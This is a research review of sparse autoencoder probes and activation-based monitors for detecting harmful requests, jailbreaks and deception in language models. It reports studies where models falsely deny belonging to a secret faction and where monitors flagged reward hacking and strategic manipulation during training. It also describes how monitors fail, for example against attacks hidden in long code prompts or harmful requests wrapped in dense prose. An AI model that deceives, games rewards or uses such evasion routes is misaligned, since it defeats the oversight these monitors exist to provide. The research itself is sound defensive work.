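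They used activations from the last token of each prompt, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The ordinary methods included logistic regression, nearest neighbors and a small neural network. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. They selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

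Reading only the last token could have put SAE probes at a disadvantage, so Kantamneni and colleagues also gave them each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. The SAE probes then beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of the 60 tasks tested, up from 2.2%. But when the baselines could also use the whole prompt, that figure fell to 8.7%.

The SAE probes also tended to generalize to unfamiliar inputs worse than logistic regression did. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't activate on the French phrase at all. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examines whether features can distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and its abstract also reports inconsistent results in new domains.

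Naming a living room in French is neither dangerous nor hard, so the resemblance to Smith and colleagues' result suggests that unfamiliarity, rather than danger, causes much of the loss. No published study appears to have compared SAE error on harmful inputs with error on harmless ones matched for length, rarity and form. Without that comparison, the evidence supports a general weakness of SAE probes, but not a special weakness on dangerous inputs.

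### Rare concepts and training data

The rarity of dangerous inputs could still make an SAE explain them worse, because learning a rare concept does little to reduce its average error. If features are at right angles, adding one that is present on a fraction p of tokens at strength s lowers the average squared error by ps². A concept with strength 10 on one token in 100,000 lowers it by 0.001, while a concept with strength 1 on one token in 100 lowers it by 0.01. An SAE with a limited dictionary will therefore tend to learn the common concept first.

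*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a safety-related example. Earlier researchers had shown that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the activations, found by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model much less likely to refuse, so an SAE that finds important concepts ought to represent it.

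Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small model. Both had 32,768 features and used 400 million tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a general collection of documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The Pile SAE largely missed the refusal direction: 32 of its features together approximated it no better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The Pile SAE's closest feature responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", whereas the chat SAE had features that became active at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. Removing the direction of one such feature suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

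The chat-trained SAE did this with fewer active features, an average of 57 on chat data compared with 75 for the other SAE, so its advantage can't be explained by using more features. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on chat data with activations from Qwen's base version, which hadn't yet learned to act as a chatbot, represented the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the Pile with activations from the chat model. However, the experiment used one small model and one SAE for each condition.

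Training on relevant data helped less in the larger test at Google DeepMind. Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat data, including the model's own answers, which closed about half the gap between sparse SAE probes and the linear probe. But the loss from using reconstructions on unfamiliar prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. Adding the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, which suggests that a shortage of relevant examples isn't the whole problem.

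### Dictionaries for rare concepts

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts but takes more compute to train. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, cite an estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary of a billion features. They instead train an existing SAE further on text about one subject, which they find by searching a large collection for passages similar to a small sample. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The resulting SAE represented more of the field's rare terms than one trained further on general text, when both had an average L0 of 100. They report similar results for toxic language.

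They also tried replacing the usual average loss with a tilted one:

L(t) = (1/t) ln[(1/N) Σ e^(t·Lᵢ)]

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, N is the number of examples and t sets the strength of the tilt. When t is close to zero, the tilted loss is close to the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss. For four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at t = 1 and 4.3 at t = 2. Training on the tilted loss therefore gives more weight to the worst-explained examples. Muhamed and colleagues found that this improved the detection of rare concepts but made the features somewhat less precise for controlling a model.

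In their practical test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. Using a specialized SAE to remove gender information raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately by 12.5%. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as Marks points out, deleting gendered words also works well on this task.

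In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to safety. They studied reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. Because safety data are scarce, they trained an SAE on 100 million tokens of general text and then on a much smaller set of safety comparisons. They identified 32 safety-related features, used them to choose training examples, and reversed the labels on those examples. Reward models trained on the altered data were much worse at judging safety but hardly any worse at judging ordinary chat. The SAE used a fixed 64 features per activation, an ordinary number, and still learned useful safety features.

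All of these methods start with text collected about a chosen subject, so they can't target a danger that nobody has anticipated. When people can already describe a danger and give examples of it, a linear probe is usually simpler and at least as accurate. Specialized dictionaries are most useful when researchers know the general area but want to find out which concepts in it the model uses.

### Nearly random features

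Better data and larger dictionaries would help less if SAEs often fail to find a model's concepts at all. Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiments on artificial data showed that SAEs miss most rare features, also tested this on real activations. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions in which parts stayed random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version came close to the ordinary SAE on several standard tests:

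| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |

But these features are less random than the comparison suggests, because the rule still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with that concept.

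A stricter version kept the encoder weights entirely random, so training could change only each feature's threshold and what the feature added to the reconstruction. Its best single features detected concepts with 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random directions therefore achieved about three-quarters of the ordinary SAE's advantage over guessing. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept fairly well by chance. If a feature predicts deception on a test set, that alone is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the model's concept of deception.

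The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed used in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when they differed only in random seed. A feature that a safety team relies on might therefore be missing from the next SAE the team trains, even with the same data and budget.

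### Where feature monitors work

SAE features can still be useful inputs to a monitor. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, used them to track the topic of an answer as a model writes it. A company might use such a monitor to notice when its billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The researchers trained small classifiers on 10,000 synthetic conversations covering seven business topics, using 150 SAE features from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B.

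With well-chosen SAE features, the classifiers scored 95% to 97% on macro-F1, which penalizes both missed tokens and false alarms and is averaged over topics. Classifiers using raw activations did about as well, but the SAE classifiers were smaller. On the 4B model, those using a fixed set of features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those using raw activations.

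On the larger model, one type of classifier scored 87.4% with the 150 features per layer that had the largest total activation, but 96.4% with the 150 that best distinguished the topics. As in the "Canada" example, the size of a feature's activation was a poor guide to whether the task needed it. These features were selected from the SAE's output, though, so the result is about which features a monitor uses rather than what the SAE preserves.

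Topics are easy to detect because they are common and usually persist for many sentences. But Mallagundla and Patel also cite favorable results for SAEs on more sensitive tasks. At the Japanese company Rakuten, SAE probes trained on synthetic examples detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes. Another study found that SAE features outperformed raw activations in safety classification, although Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the study's baseline probes read only a single token.

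### Features during deception

Deception is a better test of the worry, and the results conflict. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models a role in a game where the easiest way to win was to deny belonging to a secret faction. Every model falsely denied it at least once, though some had only two trials. In public SAEs for Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive in most of the false denials. Only one of the features the researchers looked for, labeled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-related features up or down didn't stop the false denials.

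The cause may be the labels rather than the budget. Researchers generate labels automatically from text that activates a feature, and a feature that responds to stories about betrayal may not respond when the model makes a false statement. DeLeeuw and colleagues also studied 149 prompts about insider trading, this time ignoring the labels, and found that the overall pattern of features separated cases in which a model made the trade from cases in which it refused. But the most distinctive features included those labelled "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", so the pattern may reflect whether the response involves a trade rather than deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

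The best evidence that features can expose misbehavior in a frontier model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. According to *Section 4b*, a set of published notes on the document, Anthropic selected SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). An automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training, flagged those in which a feature reached its 99th percentile, and filtered them for worrying behavior. It found several episodes of such behavior, including one in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active.

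An analysis by Failure First found that features for concealment and rule-breaking were often active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no clear sign of this. Using internal methods, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests that the model had represented, without saying so, the possibility that it was being tested. These methods included a tool that describes activations in words as well as SAEs, so the result can't be credited to SAEs alone.

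This is good evidence that SAE features can reveal something a monitor of written reasoning would miss, and it comes from the kind of long, complicated task where the worry is greatest. It doesn't show how often the features miss misbehavior. A 99th-percentile rule flags about 1% of whatever it measures, however much misbehavior there is, and the system can't flag an episode in which the relevant feature stays inactive. Estimating the miss rate would require a set of misbehavior episodes that people had found some other way. A linear probe might also have found the episodes that the features flagged.

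### How much is the feature budget to blame?

A fixed number of features per input is probably not the main cause of the SAE probes' deficit. Smith and colleagues found the deficit with *Gemma Scope* SAEs, in which the number of active features can vary, so a jailbreak that adds many concepts to a prompt doesn't exclude harmful intent by using up a fixed number of features. Kantamneni and colleagues found broadly the same results with *Gemma Scope* SAEs as with TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. Among the eight SAE designs they compared on Gemma-2-2B, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

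An average L0 that is too low is a more likely contributor. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes improved as L0 increased, while dictionary size made relatively little difference. Even when they used the SAEs with the highest L0 available at each size, the SAE probes performed worse than ordinary ones. Their result on dictionary size may not apply to rare dangers, because most of their tasks involved concepts common enough for a small dictionary to include.

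For refusals, training data clearly mattered more than the budget, since the better SAE used fewer features. For harmful intent, chat data closed about half the gap for sparse probes. One can't simply attribute the other half to the budget, dictionary size and the method itself, because changing one factor can have the same effect as changing another. A concept that is too rare for a small dictionary might get its own feature in a larger one, or in one of the same size trained on more relevant text. No study appears to have varied all these factors on the same safety task.

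The budget could matter more for deception over a long task, where many concepts may be active at once and the one that reveals the deception may be weak. The experiments that compare SAE probes with ordinary ones don't cover this case, since they mostly use single prompts, where a linear probe can recognize harmful intent almost perfectly.

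## How can a monitor correct for uneven explanation?

Operators can correct for part of the problem without knowing why an SAE explains some inputs badly, because the SAE's error on an input is available as soon as the SAE has run. A monitor can report that error, try to reduce it, compare it with the error on similar inputs, or use it to choose cases for a second check. Researchers have tested some of these corrections on real models, and the rest are still proposals.

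### Reporting the unexplained share

The cheapest correction is to show, beside each verdict, how much of the activation the features failed to reproduce:

u = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

This is the FVU for a single token. Finding no active deception feature is moderately reassuring if u is 0.05 and much less so if u is 0.40. The value of u also limits how much of any one concept the SAE can have missed, because no component of the error can be longer than the whole error. The missing part of a concept can be at most √u times as long as the activation's distance from the mean, which is 0.22 times that distance when u is 0.05 and 0.63 times when u is 0.40.

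A weak concept can be missing from the explanation even when the limit is low. In the earlier example with coefficients of 1/i, the 40th feature had about 2% of the activation's length, so it could be missing at almost any realistic u. A small u therefore can't show that an input is safe, but if the monitor raises no alert when u is large, that is little evidence of safety.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes how an explanation could look clear but omit most of the activation. Suppose an activation combines one strong cue, such as a keyword, with a remainder spread evenly over n perpendicular feature directions. A TopK SAE limited to K features keeps the cue, but on average it recovers at most about K ln n / n of the remainder. With K = 64 and n = 4,096, that is 13%. Someone reading the features would see a clear keyword and little else,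 and would need u to tell how much was missing. Real activations are less even, so the loss would normally be smaller.

Calculating u takes little compute because the decoder only has to add up the active features. With 64 of 32,768 features active, this takes 1/512 of the multiplications that the encoder needs. The monitor should report the highest values of u as well as the average, because an average over a long text can hide a few badly explained tokens. It should also leave out any direction dominated by abnormally large activations, since such a direction can make u misleadingly small.

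### Large errors as an alarm

Some researchers go further and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a small autoencoder, on safe inputs only, to reconstruct safety-related readings from different layers of the model. The autoencoder learns how those readings normally vary together, so an input that breaks the pattern produces a large error and is flagged. Because the method needs no examples of attacks, it can in principle detect new kinds.

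But an unusual input doesn't always produce a large error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can reconstruct anomalies well, even ones far outside the range of the training data. For example, a linear autoencoder that has learned to reproduce points near the center of a plane will also reproduce every other point on that plane, however distant. Similarly, a plain request for help building a bomb may consist entirely of concepts in an SAE's dictionary, in which case the SAE's error will be no larger than usual.

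A monitor can also use the number of active features to flag unusual inputs, if the SAE lets that number vary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that inputs unlike a model's usual ones activate more SAE concepts than normal, which fits what Suresh and colleagues found with scrambled text. These inputs included both successful jailbreaks and harmless text with speech-recognition errors, so the signal can't distinguish an attack from a bad transcript. The paper uses the signal mainly to repair the model, fine-tuning it so that its feature activations move back toward their normal pattern. After this training, the model refused a jailbreak that had previously worked.

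### Adding features until the error is small

AdaptiveK and SoftSAE predict how many features an activation needs before they reconstruct it. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, adds features one at a time and checks what remains after each:

1. Start with the residual r = x − b, where b is the SAE's offset.
2. Compute the product dⱼ · r for every feature direction dⱼ, and pick the feature with the largest.
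3. Add that product, z, to the feature's coefficient.
4. Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual, so that r becomes r − z dⱼ.
5. Stop if the residual is short enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

When the feature directions have length 1, each round lowers the squared error by exactly z², so the error never rises. If the algorithm stops once the squared error is below 5% of the activation's squared length, it finds every concept in the three tokens of the "Canada" example and counts them correctly, with two features for the token with strengths (3, 2), three for (3, 2, 1) and six for (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1).

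Subtracting each feature before looking for the next also helps when features overlap. Suppose features A and B have a cosine of 0.6 and only A is present, at strength 1. An encoder that reads each direction once gets 1 for A and 0.6 for B. Matching pursuit subtracts A first, so the reading for B falls to zero. If both are present at strength 1, however, matching pursuit still wrongly assigns 1.6 to whichever it picks first and 0.64 to the other.

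In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built the algorithm into an SAE called MP-SAE and tested it on images of handwritten digits. The features it picked first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones looked like single pen strokes. Its reconstructions also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs leveled off. The team's main paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), reports that MP-SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs using the same number of features on four image models.

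*From Flat to Hierarchical* trained a TopK SAE and an MP-SAE with 100 features per token, then varied the number of features after training. It used a language model with about a million parameters that had learned to write children's stories. TopK's error fell as the number rose to 100, then climbed sharply beyond that, while the MP-SAE's error kept falling. An operator could therefore give a badly explained input more features without retraining the MP-SAE, but doing the same with TopK would make the explanation worse. However, the experiment changed the number for all tokens together and didn't test a rule that stops at a different point for each token.

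Chanin's 2025 post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* tested such a rule on Gemma-2-2B. One SAE stopped when the residual's length fell below 50 or after 300 steps, and used about 85 features on average. Another stopped when the length fell below 30 or after 400 steps, and used about 265. Both explained more variance than BatchTopK SAEs that used the same number of features on average. But they were worse at detecting properties of a text from one or 16 features, and they showed more feature absorption. Chanin advises against making matching pursuit SAEs the first choice for practical interpretability work.

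A third MP-SAE, which always took 85 steps, explained slightly more variance than the one that averaged 85. A stopping rule that evens out the error spends many steps on inputs where each step removes little of it, so it improves the average inefficiently. Such a rule could still help a monitor by better explaining the worst-explained inputs, but the post gives only averages, which don't show whether it does. Two features of the post's rule could work against hard inputs. It stops at a fixed residual length, so longer activations need more steps whatever they contain, and it caps the number of steps, which cuts off the inputs that need the most. Stopping when the residual falls to a fixed fraction of the activation's length would solve the first problem.

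A more serious objection is that a small error may come from the wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with their artificial dataset in *SynthSAEBench*. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, increasing the overlap, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance while other SAE designs explained less, but the MP-SAEs' features matched the true ones less well. With so many overlapping directions available, the algorithm can nearly always find a combination that fits what is left. A monitor could then report a small unexplained share even though its explanation is mostly wrong.

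Matching pursuit also requires a lot of computation, because each step takes as much as a whole encoding pass in an ordinary SAE. Chanin's MP-SAEs with stopping rules took about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for ordinary SAEs, and training without the residual limit and the cap could take more than 100. After training, an operator could use the method only on the worst-explained tokens. If 2% of tokens got an extra 265 steps, the average computation would rise from one encoding pass per token to about six.

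*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proposes IHT-SAE, a compromise that needs less compute. It also uses the residual to correct its coefficients repeatedly, but it updates all of them at once and keeps at most k after each update, so the number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of features. This could reduce errors caused by overlap, but an input with more than k concepts would still lose some of them.

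### Thresholds for each level of difficulty

An operator who uses error as an alarm has to decide what counts as large. Suppose a monitor receives 9,000 easy inputs with an average error of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1,000 hard ones with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04. All of them are harmless, and the errors in each group follow a bell curve. (These numbers are invented.) The operator could set one threshold for everything, or a separate one for each group that about 1% of its harmless inputs exceed:

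| | One threshold: 0.25 | Group thresholds: 0.147 and 0.293 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on easy inputs | 0 of 9,000 | about 85 |
| False alarms on hard inputs | about 106 of 1,000 | about 10 |
| Odd easy input with an error of 0.18 | Passes | Raises an alarm |
| Bad hard input with an error of 0.27 | Raises an alarm | Passes |

A single threshold and group thresholds produce similar numbers of false alarms, but all of the single threshold's fall on hard inputs. The single threshold also misses an easy input whose error is four standard deviations above normal for its group. Group thresholds fix both problems, but they treat a large error on a hard input as normal. If the error is large because the SAE has left out important features, the higher threshold hides the weakness that the operator was trying to correct. A sensible monitor would use group thresholds to flag inputs that are unusual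 for their group, and would still mark any input whose error exceeds a fixed limit as badly explained.

The scheme also depends on knowing which inputs are hard, and a moderately inaccurate difficulty estimate can remove its whole benefit. Suppose the estimate puts 200 of the 1,000 hard inputs in the easy group. About 181 of them exceed the easy threshold of 0.147, and total false alarms rise from about 95 to about 274. The operator could bring the false-alarm rate in that group back to 1% by raising its threshold to 0.204, but the monitor would then again miss the unusual easy input at 0.18.

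Current estimates of task difficulty are at best moderately accurate, and they track human ratings of a problem better than the model's success on it. If an estimate measures the complexity of the text instead of the difficulty of the task, an attacker could get the more lenient threshold by wrapping a simple harmful request in dense technical prose. Dividing inputs into finer groups doesn't solve this, and it leaves less data for setting each threshold. With 100 harmless examples in a group, a threshold that flags 1% of them depends on a single example.

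Alternatively, a monitor can predict the normal error for each input from its activation, as Engels and colleagues did, and raise an alarm when the actual error is much larger. This avoids sorting inputs into groups, but the predicted error also includes any error from features that are consistently missing.

A monitor's false alarm rate can vary widely between kinds of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With one threshold for all inputs, their selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The security inputs were harder for the probe to classify, but not necessarily harder for Gemini to answer.

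Here the unevenness was partly deliberate. To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5 and false alarms on the lookalikes a weight of 2. Equalizing the false-alarm rates would require a more lenient threshold for security questions, where real attacks are most likely. Equal rates are therefore a poor goal when some groups contain more bad inputs than others. If missing a bad input is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any input with more than a 2% chance of being bad, whichever group it belongs to. Estimating that chance requires examples of bad inputs from each group, which are often scarce.

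### Distance from normal use

A monitor can measure how far an input's features are from those of known safe inputs, instead of measuring error. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that similar inputs tend to share active features. Their SAEs have around 16,000 features, but within a typical cluster of similar safe inputs from Llama 3 8B, 22 directions account for 90% of the variation. This local sparsity, as they call it, makes distances more informative because an input has to be compared with its neighbors along only a few directions.

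Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Run about 200,000 safe examples through the model and record the SAE features at the last token of each response.
2. Sort the examples into clusters with similar features, and compute each cluster's average, μ.
3. Keep only the features that are active most often across all the safe examples.
4. For a new input with features z, find the nearest cluster and add up the differences |zⱼ − μⱼ| over the features kept.
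5. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

If the method kept three features, a new input of (2.5, 3, 0) whose nearest cluster averaged (2, 0, 1) would score 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 4.5. The second feature, which is normally inactive in that cluster, contributes 3 of the 4.5.

A second method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster, adjusts the SAE slightly to suit it, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Chen and colleagues tested both on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. Neither method saw unsafe examples in training, unlike the linear probe they used for comparison:

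| Model | FreqMask-KM, AUROC | LearnedMask-LoRA, AUROC | Supervised probe, AUROC | Caught by FreqMask-KM at 5% false alarms | Caught by probe at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 29% | 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 68% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 54% | 95% |
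| Gemma 4 26B | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 26% | 94% |

FreqMask-KM's AUROC of around 0.9 is impressive for a method trained without any unsafe inputs. However, at a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed between a third and three-quarters of the unsafe inputs, while the probe missed 4% to 12%.

It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. Across the five larger models, FreqMask-KM had an average AUROC of 0.904. A Gaussian mixture model, a standard way to describe where data points are dense, scored 0.903 on raw activations without an SAE. A variant of FreqMask-KM that kept the most common features of each cluster, rather than of the whole safe set, scored 0.790. This is surprising if the method works because of local structure. Perhaps the features that distinguish an unsafe input are rare in its nearest cluster, so a mask built from that cluster's common features discards them. Keeping only features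 that are common across the safe set could similarly make rare dangers harder to detect.

These methods also raise false alarms on harmless inputs that are unlike those in the safe set. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the safe set: everyday situations to complete and ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. In three of the six models it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A hard but harmless problem could also raise a false alarm if the safe set contained few problems like it.

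They corrected this by adjusting the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, which raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.99. This is an example of the correction by groups described above, though the inputs are grouped by similar features rather than by difficulty. It worked because the unsafe inputs fell mostly into a few clusters and the new harmless inputs mostly into a few others. The adjustment can therefore work partly by raising the scores in clusters known to contain many unsafe inputs. It would do little to help detect a new attack that fell into a cluster of ordinary requests, and detecting new attacks was the original reason for training without unsafe examples.

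### Detecting harm or detecting unusual text

A monitor can also use the shape of a model's activations, which can be measured without an SAE. Viswanathan and colleagues found that less predictable texts have a higher intrinsic dimension, and they also used this measure to detect malicious prompts. They estimated the dimension at each layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a linear classifier on those estimates. The classifier can run before the model writes anything.

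They tested it on three datasets of prompts between 500 and 1,000 tokens long, and compared it with a classifier trained on the average entropy of the predictions decoded from each layer. They also ran two language models built to recognize unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Entropy | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
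|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

Viswanathan and colleagues summarize their classifier's accuracy as 90% to 95%. The comparison with the two safety models favors the linear classifiers, because they were trained on 80% of the same dataset they were tested on, while the safety models had to apply general policies to unfamiliar prompts.

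A bigger question is whether the classifier detects harm at all. In the Attack dataset, the harmful examples were jailbreak prompts and the harmless ones were passages from the Pile, so the classifier could succeed by distinguishing chatbot instructions from ordinary documents. Entropy alone reached 98% on this dataset, which suggests that the two kinds of text differ greatly in how predictable they are, and that difference may have nothing to do with harm.

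The Jailbreak dataset results don't clearly show that intrinsic dimension captures something entropy misses. Intrinsic dimension did far better than entropy on longer prompts, but on prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, entropy reached 88% to 98% and intrinsic dimension only 59% to 68%. A stable signal of malice wouldn't reverse like this, so the results probably depend on which prompts happen to fall in each length range. Intrinsic dimension also takes many tokens to estimate, so it can't be used on a one-line request.

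Versions of the classifier trained on the Malicious or Attack datasets also worked well on the others, which counts in its favor. Viswanathan and colleagues take this as evidence that malicious prompts have a common geometry. But the prompts could equally have a jailbreak style in common, since jailbreaks often include long role-plays and strange instructions. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates would test this, because a classifier that flagged those too would be detecting the templates. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to treat a high intrinsic dimension as a sign of unusual text and to expect false alarms on harmless text that is hard to predict.

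### A probe on the raw activation

An operator can also run a linear probe on the raw activation alongside the SAE. Most of the evidence that such probes detect known dangers better than SAE features do comes from real models, where nobody knows the true concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the true concepts are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that linear probes had an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, even though the data consisted entirely of the kind of features that SAEs are designed to find.

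The SAE is still useful for dangers that nobody thought to collect examples of. When the probe raises an alarm but the relevant SAE features are inactive, this suggests that the SAE left the concept out. If a feature is active but the probe raises no alarm, the input may differ from the probe's training examples, or the feature may respond to something other than its label. The activations alone are not enough to settle either case, so both should go to a check that uses more compute, such as a language model that reads the whole conversation.

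*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides evidence for combining monitors of different types. It reports that a probe and a small separate classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped much less. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's than a second classifier's did, even though the probe and classifier were trained on the same data.

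### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier check

Running a second language model on every input could double the cost of a service, so operators check inputs in stages. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The monitor treats an input as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty in these figures is large. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

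This arrangement relies on the first stage having low confidence when it is wrong. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a lightweight text classifier as the first stage, which passes an input on only if its score is close to the decision boundary. On prompts that attackers had disguised, the classifier often gave wrong scores far from the boundary, and with a narrow margin only 6% of these prompts reached the second stage. Widening the margin raised that share to 55% and improved F1 by 33 points, but the second stage then had to process about nine times as many of these prompts.

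Long inputs can produce the same kind of confident mistake. Kramár and colleagues hid attacks in prompts that were mostly code, many of them more than 900,000 tokens long. A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks, because the few harmful tokens hardly changed the average. The probe they selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3%. Training another probe on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

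Staged monitors therefore need criteria for escalating inputs other than the first stage's uncertainty. Obvious candidates are a large unexplained share, disagreement between the probe and the SAE, and unusual distance from normal use. Each adds second-stage checks in proportion to the number of inputs it selects. If the probe's uncertainty already sends 8% of inputs to the second stage, adding the worst-explained 2% raises the number of checks by at most a quarter.

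Random checks would cover cases in which none of these signals appears. Suppose the operator sends 300 randomly chosen hard inputs that raised no alarm to the second stage, which finds no problems. If the second stage is reliable, the monitor probably misses problems in fewer than 1% of such inputs. The operator has to sample hard inputs separately to learn this. If one input in ten is hard, a random sample of 300 from all inputs that raised no alarm would include only about 30 hard ones, too few to reliably detect a miss rate of several percent.

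### What deployed monitors do

Google has deployed probes in Gemini that draw on work by Kramár and colleagues. But no public account of a deployed monitor appears to describe a feature budget, threshold or escalation rule that depends on the input's difficulty. McKenzie and colleagues point to a research design called Truncated Polynomial Classifiers, which extends a linear probe with terms for combinations of coordinates and can use a little more computation on some inputs than on others.

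In practice, staged monitors come closest to correcting for uneven explanation because they run further checks when it is unclear whether an input resembles an attack. But a very hard mathematics problem that looks nothing like an attack gets a low score and no further check, even if the SAE has explained almost none of it.
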